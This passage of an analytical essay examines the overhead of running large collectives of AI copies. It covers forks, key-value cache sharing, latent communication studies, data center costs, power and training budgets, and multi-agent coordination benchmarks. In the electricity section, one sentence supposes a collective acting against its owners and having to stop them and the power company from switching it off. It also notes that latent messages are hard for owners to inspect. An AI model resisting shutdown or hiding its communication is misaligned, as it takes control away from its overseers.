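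The subagent returns its results as text, which another instance has to check and combine with the rest. Copying the weights removes none of this work, although it means the two instances use words the same way. Not knowing the background can also be an advantage. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* advises users who want an unbiased analysis to ask for a subagent that has not seen the earlier discussion.

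### Duplicating a context

An operator can also copy an instance partway through its work, including everything in its context. Programmers call this a fork. A fork in Claude Code starts with the original's whole conversation, instructions and tools. Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* describes a similar arrangement for Qwen's coding tool, and *Capture the lifecycle* (2026) describes one in OpenAI's Codex.

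A fork needs no briefing on what happened before the split, and it can also skip most of the computation needed to read that earlier context. A language model computes a large set of numbers for each token it reads and stores them in a key-value cache, which it uses as it writes. A fork can use the original's cache instead of computing its own.

*SPORK* (2026) measured the saving in a system where a fork prepares a request to other software while the original is still reasoning. With a 32-billion-parameter model and a 15,000-token context, rereading the context took about 1.3 seconds, and using the existing cache took 0.05 seconds. Writing the request took another 0.3 seconds either way, so the total fell from 1.6 seconds to 0.35.

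The savings grow with the number of forks. The collective has to read 500,000 tokens if 500 instances read a 1,000-token memo separately, but only 1,000 if one instance reads it and then forks 500 times. The machines still have to store the cache where each fork can use it, and every fork uses it for each token it writes. The beginning of each fork's context also has to match the original exactly, so *ContextPipe* (2026) takes an exact snapshot of the original's reusable context at the moment of the split.

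Forks' contexts start to differ as soon as they begin work. Suppose 100 forks each read another 50,000 tokens. To take in everything the others have read, each would have to read 4.95 million more tokens, almost five times what fits in a one-million-token context. They would therefore have to summarize, even if copying took no time or compute.

A fork also can't simply paste part of another fork's cache into the middle of its own. The numbers stored for a piece of text depend on what came before it, so the same memo is stored differently in an instance that has just read a contract than in one that has just read a repair manual. *KVCOMM* (2025) tries to adjust stored numbers to a new context, which is harder than reusing them when all the preceding text is identical.

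*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes a system that avoids merging. Each fork works on its own copy of the files, and the system replaces the original with the copy from the first fork to succeed and discards the rest. In one example, an agent tries three strategies with two variants of each. If all six forks run for equally long, the system discards five sixths of the work. This may be worthwhile when the job needs only one answer and nobody can tell in advance which approach will work. It doesn't help a collective designing an aircraft, because the aircraft needs both wings and engines.

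Forks are also poor at checking each other's work. The Claude Code handbook warns that if a user asks for a check, Claude may give the job to a fork, which is a copy of the conversation that produced the work. If the original instance misread the specification, the fork starts with the same misreading.

### Exchanging internal states

Patel expects AI workers to go further and send each other their internal states directly, with "approximately no miscommunication, ever again." Researchers have been testing simple versions of this since at least 2023.

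*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a system in which instances of one model work as a team without writing to each other. In one version, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence. In the other, specialists in mathematics, science and code work separately, and a fourth instance combines their results. Instead of choosing a word at each step, an instance feeds the numbers from its last layer back in as its next input, for up to 80 steps. The system then places that instance's cache in front of the next instance's cache, and only the last instance writes an answer in words.

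Zou and colleagues tried this on nine sets of test questions with models of 3 to 14 billion parameters, small by current standards. Compared with teams that exchanged text, the sequential version produced 70.8 percent fewer output tokens, ran about 4 times as fast, and was on average 2.8 percent more accurate. The version with specialists produced 83.7 percent fewer output tokens, ran 4.3 times as fast, and was on average 4.6 percent more accurate. They also report a gain of 14.6 percent over a single model working alone, which includes any benefit of having a team at all.

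Their results for problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest, show how much of a team's overhead can disappear. These are for the sequential version with an 8-billion-parameter model:

| | Correct answers | Output tokens | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One instance alone | 46.7% | 14,692 | 450 seconds |
| Team exchanging text | 53.3% | 45,088 | 3,150 seconds |
| Team exchanging internal states | 53.3% | 8,699 | 820 seconds |

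The text team took 2,700 seconds longer than the single instance, and the LatentMAS team took 370 seconds longer for the same accuracy. The time saved comes from faster reasoning as well as faster communication. Most members of the LatentMAS team never wrote out their reasoning, and the team produced fewer tokens than even the single instance, which had no one to communicate with.

It is also unclear how much the instances learn from each other's messages. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this by replacing each message with one the sender had produced for a different problem. On a set of harder mathematics problems, real messages raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 15 percentage points, while messages about the wrong problem raised it by 8.3. More than half of the gain therefore did not depend on anything the sender had worked out about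 the actual problem. This may be because any such message gives the receiver additional computation to draw on.

*On the Role of Learned Alignment Matrices in LatentMAS* reports that on mathematics and science, the system performed about as well or better with no transfer of internal states between instances. The transfer helped with writing code, but exchanging text helped substantially more. So far, the evidence that sharing internal states makes teams more efficient is much stronger than the evidence that it helps copies understand each other.

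A simpler experiment shows that specific facts can pass from one copy of a model to another through its cache. Deng, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation*, gave one copy of a small model a passage of text and gave another copy the same passage with the answer to a question blanked out. The second copy answered 18 percent of the questions correctly from the blanked passage alone and 66.5 percent when it could read the full passage. With access to the first copy's cache as well as its own, it answered 55.5 percent correctly, which rose to 69.5 percent after a little training. With 200 questions, the difference between 69.5 percent and the 66.5 percent from reading the full passage is not statistically significant.

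This worked only between near-identical models. When the sender came from another model family, the receiver never got more than 8 percent right, which is worse than with no help. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, a sender whose cache scored 0.9994 against the receiver's could pass on answers, but at 0.9933 the benefit was gone. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, note that most earlier work on exchanging caches used duplicate copies of one model, and *Agent Primitives* (2026) limits its own experiments to instances of the same model for this reason.

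Different models can exchange caches if somebody trains a translator between them. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) did this and reports about 3 to 5 percent higher accuracy than exchanging text, at 2.5 times the speed. But if each translator works in one direction between two models, ten models need 90 translators. This matters for Patel's company because he also expects it to train specialized versions of its workers. The more their weights diverge, the more likely they are to need translators or go back to text.

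Patel himself suggests in a footnote that AI workers might do better to keep using discrete tokens, because compressing a thought into a short message makes the sender decide what matters. A cache contains everything the sender has read, relevant or not, and takes up room in the receiver's context. Exchanging caches directly could therefore remove most of the effort of writing a message but still leave the sender to choose what to send and to whom.

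### Merging, checking and confirming the sender

Suppose two copies have each rewritten the same part of a program, one to make it faster and the other to make it safer. If they exchange complete internal states, each can more easily find out what the other did, but merging the changes is still new work, because they have to decide which version to keep or how to write a third that has both advantages.

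Internal states also make checking harder for people, who can't read them. Zou and colleagues added a debugging mode that converts them into text. To inspect a collective's messages routinely, its owners would have to pay for this translation and for somebody to read the results. They would also need some assurance that the text matched what the copies had exchanged.

Armies use codes and passwords to confirm who is on the radio. Copies of one model need something similar, perhaps more than soldiers do, because they all write in the same style and nobody could recognize an impostor by its writing. An ordinary digital signature can show, with very little overhead, which account sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. Systems that exchange caches have mostly not addressed this problem yet. *KVMARK* (2026), which proposes a hidden mark to reveal tampering, notes that earlier work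 on making these exchanges more efficient left out such protection.

A signature cannot show that the sender is right. An instance that has read a forged document will pass on its conclusions in good faith, and any copy that receives its full internal state also receives the forgery. Someone has to check the original evidence, preferably an instance that has not seen the sender's reasoning.

### Burdens and verdicts

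| Burden | What copying or being software does | Why | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Removes it | The operator loads the same weights again | Nothing except the machines |
| Individual training | Shrinks it | The developer pays per model, not per member | Briefing each copy on its job |
| Food, housing and medical care | Moves them | Software has no body | Power, cooling and repair of the machines |
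| Pay and personnel records | Shrinks them | Copies draw no salary, and any copy can fill any post | Budgets for computing power, and logs of access and actions |
| Leave and rotation | Shrinks them | Instances don't get tired | Handovers when a context fills up |
| Discipline | Shrinks it inside the collective and moves it to the boundary | Copies start with the same aims | Conflicting instructions, and oversight by the owners |
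| Command staff | Shrinks it, more in headcount than in tokens | One instance can read reports from many others | Reading the reports and deciding between plans |
| Signals | Shrinks them | Forks share their past, and copies can exchange caches | Choosing what to send, and confirming who sent it |
| Intelligence | Mostly leaves it | Copies can interpret reports but can't know what none of them has observed | Observing and reporting local facts |
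| Supply and repair | Moves them for computer work and mostly leaves them for physical work | Equipment wears out whoever controls it | Parts, fuel and delivery |
| Merging results | Leaves it | Forks diverge as soon as they start work | Combining the parts, or discarding all but one |
| Checking | Leaves it and may increase it | Copies share blind spots | Reviewers with fresh contexts or different weights |

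## What it takes to keep the instances running

The machines that run AI instances need electricity, cooling, repairs and eventually replacement. An army's headcount includes its cooks and mechanics, but a count of AI instances leaves out the equipment and technicians that keep the machines running. The cost of this support therefore limits how many instances an operator can afford, but it doesn't reduce the fraction of running instances that are free to work.

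Machine support matters more for estimates that start from computing power or money, such as Karnofsky's estimate of several hundred million copies, because the estimator has to subtract it before calculating the number of copies.

### The data center tax

Large online services run as many small programs spread over thousands of machines. When a program needs data from another machine, it sends a request, and both machines convert the data into and out of a form the network can carry. Engineers call this work, along with chores such as compression and memory handling, the data center tax. At Google it took up almost 30 percent of processor time across tens of thousands of machines in the years before 2015.

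Facebook's numbers look much worse than Google's, but much of the gap could come from differences in counting, as it did for the army in Iraq. In *Accelerometer* (2020), Sriraman and Dhanotia found that some of the seven main Facebook services they studied spent as little as 18 percent of their cycles on their core job, a tooth-to-tail ratio of 1 to 4.6. That is the lowest figure of the seven, while Google's is for its whole fleet. Sriraman and Dhanotia also count everything outside the core job as overhead, whereas the Google figure covers only certain common tasks.

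More recent fleet figures cover only parts of the tax. *Cohet* (2025), a paper on faster communication hardware, cites 7.1 percent of processor cycles at Google for remote procedure calls, in which one machine asks another to do something, and 6.7 percent for data conversion in seven services at Meta. These figures shouldn't be added, because they come from different companies and because data conversion is part of making a call.

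Some of this tax is coordination, since a single machine that held everything would have no data to send. But that coordination uses none of the model's tokens. The tax also falls mostly on general-purpose processors, while language models do most of their computing on specialized chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs). The old percentages are therefore a poor guide to the overhead of an AI collective.

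### How much of a chip's speed a model uses

AI chips can do arithmetic faster than the rest of the system can supply them with numbers. The usual measure of how much of their speed a model uses is model FLOPs utilization, or MFU, where FLOPs are arithmetic operations. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) defines it as

MFU = (tokens per second × operations needed per token) / (peak operations per second).

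Training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use. A model that uses 10 billion weights per token therefore needs 60 billion operations per token, and a chip with a peak speed of 2,250 trillion operations per second could process at most 37,500 tokens a second. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that steady training on Nvidia B300 chips, which have that peak speed, used 21 percent of it (a measure called MFU). In this example, that would be about 7,900 tokens a second. The figure drops to 18 percent when the slow periods after restarts are included, so the developers lost about a seventh of their output to restarts.

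Other figures are higher. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) puts the figure for training leading models at 40 to 70 percent, a range taken from earlier publications. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) describes a run on 256 newer chips with a reported figure of 26 percent, or 33 percent after counting calculations that the chips repeated because storing the first results would have taken too much memory. The higher number is better for judging how busy the chips were, and the lower one for judging how much useful work they did.

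Utilization tends to fall when a training run uses more chips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) estimates that communication takes 10 to 15 percent of the time with 64 chips. Splitting a model into four successive stages adds 15 to 25 percent idle time, because the later stages wait at the start and the earlier ones wait at the end. On a cluster of 512 chips, assigning machines at random can make a job two or three times slower, because the data has to cross congested parts of the network.

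These losses are a diseconomy of scale, but they depend on the size of a single job. A running copy needs only enough chips to hold the model and its context. Doubling the number of copies doubles the number of chips without making any copy harder to run.

The bottleneck in running a model is how fast the chip can read memory. To write each token, the chip has to read every weight the model uses for it. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights per token, which take up 200 billion bytes, and the chip can read 8 trillion bytes a second. The chip can then read the weights 40 times a second, so one instance can write 40 tokens a second. At two operations per weight, this uses less than half a percent of a B300's peak computing speed.

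If 64 instances write at once, the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. In principle they all keep writing at 40 tokens a second, and utilization rises to about 23 percent. This requires the instances to use the same weights, so copies of one model cost less to run than a mixture of models. But the chip must read each instance's key-value cache separately, so the benefit shrinks as contexts get longer. Adding instances also stops helping once the chip is fully busy, which here would take about 280 of them. A collective of a million therefore gains little more per instance from sharing weights than a collective of a few thousand.

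In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (2026), Denain and Wu assume lower utilization when a model spends much of its time writing than when it trains on existing text. They use 15 to 35 percent for training on existing text. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, they give 5 to 20 percent in the main text but 1 to 10 percent in the appendix, which shows how uncertain these assumptions are.

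Karnofsky's estimate implicitly assumes that chips are equally efficient at training and running a model. If they reach 30 percent of peak speed in training but 10 percent when running the model, the same machines can run about 100 million copies instead of 300 million.

A chip at 20 percent utilization is not therefore 80 percent tail, just as a truck that averages a quarter of its top speed is not three quarters tail.

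### Buildings, spare machines and repairs

A data center's power usage effectiveness (PUE) is its total electricity use divided by the electricity used by its computing equipment. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an industry average of 1.52, which means 34 percent of the electricity goes to cooling, power conversion and other overhead. New, large sites routinely report a PUE of 1.3 or less, which puts their overhead at 23 percent or less.

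Large sites are also often newer, so their size may not explain the whole difference. The saving also depends on the size of each site rather than the size of the collective, so ten sites that each have a PUE of 1.3 still use 23 percent of their electricity on overhead.

Operators also keep some machines idle to handle sudden demand. Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) includes these machines in the energy used per prompt, along with the AI chips, the ordinary processors and memory beside them, and the building's overhead. For comparison, it also gives a narrower method that counts only the AI chips. A collective with plenty of work that could wait would need less idle capacity, because it could run that work when urgent demand was low.

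Failures are a bigger problem for one large job than for many separate ones. Suppose each chip fails once every five years on average. A training run on 10,000 chips would have a failure about every four hours, and one on 100,000 chips about every 26 minutes. If each failure stops the whole run, the larger run loses a much greater share of its time. A hundred thousand chips running separate copies would fail just as often, but each failure would interrupt only the copies on the affected machines.

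Chips also need replacing. Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026) reports that one in three operators typically replaces its servers every three years. On that schedule, a fleet of a million chips needs about 900 new ones a day. A larger fleet needs more, but the share of chips replaced each day stays the same.

People still do most of the physical maintenance, but they are rarely on an AI company's payroll. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, but it rents most of its hardware. The technicians who replace parts work for its suppliers, much as contractors in Iraq supported the army without being counted as soldiers. If one technician looked after 1,000 chips and each chip ran 64 copies, there would be 64,000 copies per technician. Even at a tenth of that ratio, the human tail would be tiny,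 but the copies would depend on it until robots could do the repairs.

### Chips and electricity

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the 2025 fleet was equivalent to 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, down from 1.9 two years earlier, presumably because newer chips do more work with the same power. A million instances, each using one H100-equivalent, would draw about 1.1 gigawatts, as much as roughly 860,000 American homes.

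Karnofsky's copies each need 10^14 operations per second, about a tenth of an H100's peak speed. At 10 percent utilization, each copy would occupy a whole chip, so 100 million copies would need 100 million chips and about 110 gigawatts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operational AI computing at the end of 2025. This implies a world total equivalent to about 12 to 17 million H100s, and the copies would need six to nine times that many.

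This doesn't refute Karnofsky, because in his scenario somebody already has enough computing power to train the model. OpenAI's fleet would also pass 100 million H100-equivalents in three years if it kept quadrupling annually, as it did in 2024 and 2025. But a collective can't expand like this just by copying itself, because somebody has to make the chips, build the sites and connect them to power.

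Anthropic's finances give an idea of how much a company has to arrange in advance. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company had $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases in November 2026, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. About $70.7 billion of it was due in the year ending September 2027, and much of the rest extended through 2045.

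Growing faster than planned costs extra. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, at significantly higher prices than under its long-term contracts. Its total spending on computing and infrastructure was $18.8 billion for the first nine months, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*, and $8.95 billion for the first six. Short-term computing therefore made up about half of that spending in the third quarter. A collective that expanded suddenly would also pay higher prices, and a very large one would push prices up further by competing for a limited supply.

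A long contract doesn't guarantee control either. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* lists a deal worth up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, which also develops its own models. Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once initial periods end in early 2027.

Electricity involves still more outsiders. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that Anthropic has promised to pay for all grid upgrades needed to connect its data centers and to bring new generation online. In June 2026, federal regulators ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. Even with its owners' support, a collective would have to wait for these decisions like any other customer. If it acted against its owners, it would also have to stop them and the power company from switching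 it off.

### The training bill

Copying a model spreads its training cost over all the copies, but that cost can include either the final training run alone or all the research and development behind the model. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs for released models. Most of the rest went to experiments, training data production and other research.

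Suppose each copy occupies one chip for a year at $2 an hour, which is within the range of prices that Denain and Wu use. Running it then costs $17,520. The table spreads the two training costs over a small fleet and a large one:

| | 100,000 copies | 10 million copies |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs, per copy | $5,000 | $50 |
| Share of training and running cost | 22% | 0.3% |
| All research and development computing, per copy | $50,000 | $500 |
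| Share of training and running cost | 74% | 2.8% |

The final runs produced several models, so a single model would cost less. The result also depends heavily on the cost of running each copy. If 64 copies share a chip, each costs $274 a year, and the full research budget is still 65 percent of the total with ten million copies.

In practice, AI companies have not let this share shrink as they grow. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic divided its spending on computing as follows:

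| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |
| Serving paying customers | 44% | 27% |
| Free access, at most | 5% | 7% |
| Training, research and internal use, at least | 52% | 66% |

Anthropic nearly quadrupled its spending, and the share that went to training and research rose by 14 percentage points. The company used its growth to develop new models as well as run more copies of the old ones. Spreading a fixed cost over more copies saves money only if the developer stops increasing that cost.

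The figures for OpenAI are less clear. Epoch AI estimates that the company divided its 2025 computing about evenly between R&D and serving. Quartz (2026), citing leaked accounts, reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for R&D and $6.05 billion for the cost of revenue, a split of 64 to 36. These payments cover only one supplier, and the cost-of-revenue category may leave out some of the cost of serving free users.

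Not all of Anthropic's 66 percent corresponds to an army's schools, because the category includes internal use. Financial Express reports that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, and those instances were doing the company's work. If a collective's goal is to design better AI, most of its research computing counts as tooth.

### Why these shares don't add up

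Adding up the percentages for each kind of machine support would give nonsense. The 30 percent data center tax, the 79 percent of peak speed that the Beam developers didn't reach, the 34 percent of electricity that an average site uses on overhead, and Anthropic's 66 percent for training and research add up to 209 percent. Each is a share of something different:

| Kind of support | Share of what | What happens as the collective grows |
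|---|---|---|
| Data center tax | Cycles of ordinary processors | Probably levels off once the work is spread over many machines |
| Unused chip speed in training | Peak arithmetic speed | Rises when one job uses more chips |
| Unused chip speed when running copies | Peak arithmetic speed | Falls until each chip has enough copies, then stays constant |
| Cooling and power losses | Electricity | Fall with the size of each site, but not with the number of sites |
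| Replacement | Chips in the fleet | Stays constant if chips last equally long |
| Training one model | Spending on computing | Falls in proportion to the number of copies, or nearly so |
| Developing new models | Spending on computing | Depends on how much the developer chooses to spend |

Shares can be combined only when they refer to the same quantity, and then usually by multiplying the fractions that remain after each loss. At a site with a PUE of 1.3, about 77 of every 100 units of electricity reach the computing equipment. Suppose idle machines use 10 percent of that, and ordinary processors and memory use 20 percent of the rest. About 55 units are left for AI chips that are running copies. If those copies use half their tokens to coordinate with each other, about 28 of the original 100 units go to the work itself.

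## What present multi-agent systems spend on coordination

The idea that copies would use half their tokens to coordinate was only an assumption. Researchers have measured the effort in small teams of AI agents, and in one set of controlled experiments communication took up more than half of a team's turns. On average those teams did no better than one agent working alone. (An agent is an instance that carries out a task in steps, often using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.)

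Most of the teams had fewer than ten members and none had more than 100, so they are better evidence of what goes wrong when copies coordinate than of how much effort a million copies would put into coordination.

### One agent and four kinds of team

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares single agents with four kinds of team on the same tasks. In an independent team, the agents never communicate, and the system simply joins their outputs. Members of a decentralized team debate until they agree. A centralized team has an orchestrator that divides the work and checks the results. A hybrid team also has an orchestrator, but its members can write to each other directly.

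The experiments covered 260 combinations of model, task and organization, using six sets of tasks and nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The newest models were GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main experiments, teams had at most four members, and most teams consisted of copies of one model. Each team had the same total number of steps as the single agent, so each member had fewer. The experiments therefore tested whether dividing a fixed amount of effort helps, which is a harder test for teams than adding more effort.

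| Organization | Turns per task | Extra turns compared with one agent | Extra turns as a share of the team's total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | | | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 37% | 37.0% |
| Decentralized | 26.1 | 263% | 72% | 47.7% |
| Centralized | 27.7 | 285% | 74% | 46.3% |
| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 84% | 45.2% |

Coordination accounts for 515 / 615, or 84 percent, of the hybrid team's total, and this share is the figure to compare with an army's tail.

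A turn is one round of reasoning and response. Kim and colleagues sometimes describe these overheads as extra tokens, but the percentages match their turn counts exactly. They also report that every arrangement had the same total of reasoning tokens, averaging 4,800 per attempt, so a single agent could use about 670 per turn and a hybrid team about 110.

Another of their measurements, successes per 1,000 tokens, suggests that the teams did use more tokens. The printed figures can't be right, because a single agent would succeed once every 15 tokens, but a mistake in the unit would not affect the ratios between the teams and a single agent. Combined with the success rates, these ratios imply that independent teams used 1.3 times as many tokens as one agent, decentralized teams 2.9 times, centralized teams 3.1 times and hybrid teams 4.8 times. The extra tokens would make up 21, 66, 68 and 79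 percent of the teams' respective totals. Both measurements could be correct if the 4,800 tokens leave out the tokens the agents read.

Some of the extra effort was repetition rather than coordination. Independent teams sent no messages and still took 4.2 more turns than one agent, because their members did much of the same work separately. If the other teams repeated about as much work, communication accounts for 56 percent of the turns in a decentralized team, 59 percent in a centralized one and 74 percent in a hybrid one. This assumption is reasonable because members' outputs overlapped to a similar degree in all four kinds of team.

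All three kinds of team that communicated sent about 11 messages per task (messages per turn multiplied by turns), so the number of messages doesn't explain why the hybrid teams were so much slower. But hybrid teams misread messages, assigned work twice or lost track of each other's progress in 12.4 percent of cases, compared with 1.8 percent for centralized teams and 3.2 percent for decentralized ones. Having two channels for instructions seems to have caused problems that outweighed the benefit of the extra contact.

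Working products may spend more than these experimental teams. Kim and colleagues, citing Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system, say that agents consume 15 times more tokens. If the baseline were one agent doing the same job, 93 percent of the tokens would be extra. But Kim and colleagues don't give the baseline, and the figure is Anthropic's own, so it can't serve as a measurement of coordination.

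### Where teams help

The averages hide very large differences between tasks. The next table shows, for each set of tasks, the success rates of a single agent and of the best of the four kinds of team.

| Tasks | One agent | Best team | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralized) | +80.8% |
| Searching the web | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralized) | +9.2% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralized) | +5.6% |
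| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +1.7% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2.1% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39.1% |

In the financial tasks, one agent could study a company's regulatory filings while another read the news and a third looked at its operations, without waiting for each other. A single agent went through the same sources one by one and often ran out of steps before it had covered enough of them.

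The planning tasks asked agents to make objects in the video game Minecraft. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall, in three turns. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Looking up the recipe took one step and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had much to do. Independent teams did worst on these tasks, with a success rate of 17.0 percent, 70 percent lower than a single agent's.

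Kim and colleagues also propose a simple rule that adding agents tends not to help once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. They reason that a good single agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, while the team still has to spend effort on coordination. On the software and command-line tasks, the rule correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases.

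The table includes exceptions to the rule. Single agents were well above the threshold in office work, but decentralized teams still did slightly better. On the command-line tasks, single agents were below the threshold, and centralized teams did 19 percent worse. The statistical support is also weaker than it looks. Kim and colleagues calculate the threshold from how the effect of adding agents changes with the single agent's success rate. That relationship lost statistical significance when they corrected for either the number of effects tested or having only six sets of tasks. The finding that teams do better on tasks that single agents also do well on stayed significant under both corrections, as one would expect.

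Their full model predicts 37 percent of the variation in success among combinations held back from fitting (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A version that uses only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents predicts 36 percent. The measurements of turns, messages and repeated work therefore add about one percentage point. The full model is better at choosing among organizations. It picked the best of the five for 87 percent of the held-out cases, but only within kinds of task already used in fitting. *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the version published by Nature Machine Intelligence in 2026, calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

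As models improve, a single agent will score above 45 percent on more tasks, so the rule implies that teams will become less useful for any given task. This matters less for a very large collective, because its owners would presumably use it for jobs that no single instance can finish. Those jobs are below the threshold by definition, though some may be as hard to divide as the Minecraft tasks.

### The same tokens spent on more attempts

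A team can look good merely because it uses more computing than the single agent it competes with. A fairer comparison is to have one model attempt a question several times separately and take the most common answer. The attempts never communicate, so any advantage the team has over this vote must come from something other than extra computing.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, reanalyzed nine studies. Compared with voting, or with a single agent on a matched budget, teams of agents scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and did no better in 74 percent of 474 comparisons. Teams had beaten a single attempt in 123 cases, but in 53 of those they did not beat a vote. The nine studies are not a random sample, because six were skeptical audits to begin with. Many of the tests are also short questions rather than long projects.

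One of the nine, by Choi and colleagues, is especially informative because the vote and the debate start from the same answers. Single attempts were right 67.0 percent of the time. Taking the most common of five agents' first answers raised this to 74.7 percent. The five agents then debated, which used more tokens, and accuracy fell to 71.5 percent. Debate appears to add 4.5 points when compared only with a single attempt, although the vote was more accurate before the debate began.

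Sajjadi Mohammadabadi has a simple model of how this can happen. In each round, a wrong agent becomes right with probability u, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability v. Accuracy then moves towards u / (u + v), whatever its starting value. If u is 0.2 and v is 0.1, a group that starts at 50 percent rises towards 67 percent, and one that starts at 80 percent falls towards it. The model would also help to explain why working in teams hurts performance most where single agents are already good. The real probabilities presumably depend on how many of the other agents agree.

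Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran a debate among five copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on 250 difficult multiple-choice questions. Three rounds used 19,571 tokens per question. Fifteen separate answers would have used about 13,100. The difference is about a third of the debate's tokens, and most of it presumably went to reading the other copies' messages. The debaters were right 56.7 percent of the time. A vote among 16 separate answers was right 58.1 percent of the time and used 13,982 tokens, though the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

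A third is a smaller share than in Kim and colleagues' teams. But if 100 copies debated in the same way, with each reading every other copy's latest message, reading would take up about 92 percent of the tokens.

The debate also made wrong answers harder to spot. After debating, all five copies agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4 percent of the questions, compared with 2.4 percent when five copies answered separately. A supervisor can use disagreement among separate copies to decide which answers to check, and debating eliminated much of that disagreement without making the answers more accurate.

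Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens. They tested five kinds of team, using models from three families, on questions that required combining several facts. Single agents did as well or better unless they had trouble using everything in their context. "Outperform" in the title is rather strong, since Sajjadi Mohammadabadi puts the single agents' average lead at 0.7 percentage points. Teams are slightly ahead if one of the five arrangements, which was really a single agent refining its own work, is excluded.

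In most of these tests, every agent saw the same question and evidence. Messages can't add information in that case, although they may prompt an agent to think of something it had missed. But the members of an army or a large company know different things and have to combine what they know.

### Copies that each hold part of the data

In *SILO-BENCH*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) divided the data for a problem equally among 2 to 100 copies of one model and required every copy to arrive at the complete answer. The copies could send private messages, broadcast to everyone or share files, and they decided for themselves what to send. The 1,620 experiments covered 30 problems and three open models (DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B).

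The problems come in three levels of difficulty. In the easiest problems, such as finding the largest number, each copy can work out a partial result and send it to a collector. In the middle level, which includes computing a running total, copies mainly need information from their neighbors. In the hardest problems, such as sorting a list that is spread among all the copies, a copy may need information from any other copy. For comparison, a single copy received all the data at once. The table shows success rates for GPT-OSS-120B. The figures in parentheses show the share of the single copy's success rate that the team lost.

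| Copies in the team | Collecting results | Working with neighbors | Exchanging with everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% alone, 82% as a team (15% lost) | 90% alone, 62% as a team (31% lost) | 80% alone, 41% as a team (49% lost) |
| 10 | 77% alone, 51% as a team (33% lost) | 73% alone, 22% as a team (70% lost) | 60% alone, 9% as a team (85% lost) |
| 50 | 33% alone, 18% as a team (46% lost) | 30% alone, 6% as a team (80% lost) | 27% alone, 0% as a team (all lost) |
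| 100 | 20% alone, 10% as a team (50% lost) | 13% alone, 5% as a team (62% lost) | 10% alone, 0% as a team (all lost) |

The single copy also does worse in the lower rows of the table, because the total amount of data grows with the team. It fails at least four times out of five when given 100 times as much data as one team member holds. The teams' success rates therefore fall both because the team is larger and because the problem is larger, so the percentages in parentheses are a better measure of the loss due to coordination.

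Even these figures may understate the loss. In their overall summary, Liu and colleagues report an average success rate of 34 percent for GPT-OSS-120B in teams of two, but the three rates in the table average 62 percent. The two averages may cover different ways of communicating. By the lower average, pairs would lose about 61 percent of the single copy's success rate instead of 31 percent.

Identical weights did not solve the coordination problem. The copies were good at finding a sensible structure. In teams of 20 looking for the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to the same copy without being told to. The copies were worse at judging when they had enough information to answer. In one run, a copy submitted 208 after contacting only 28 of 100 members, and the right answer was 114. In another, 100 copies calculating a checksum settled on 12 different answers, although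 86 of them gave the same one.

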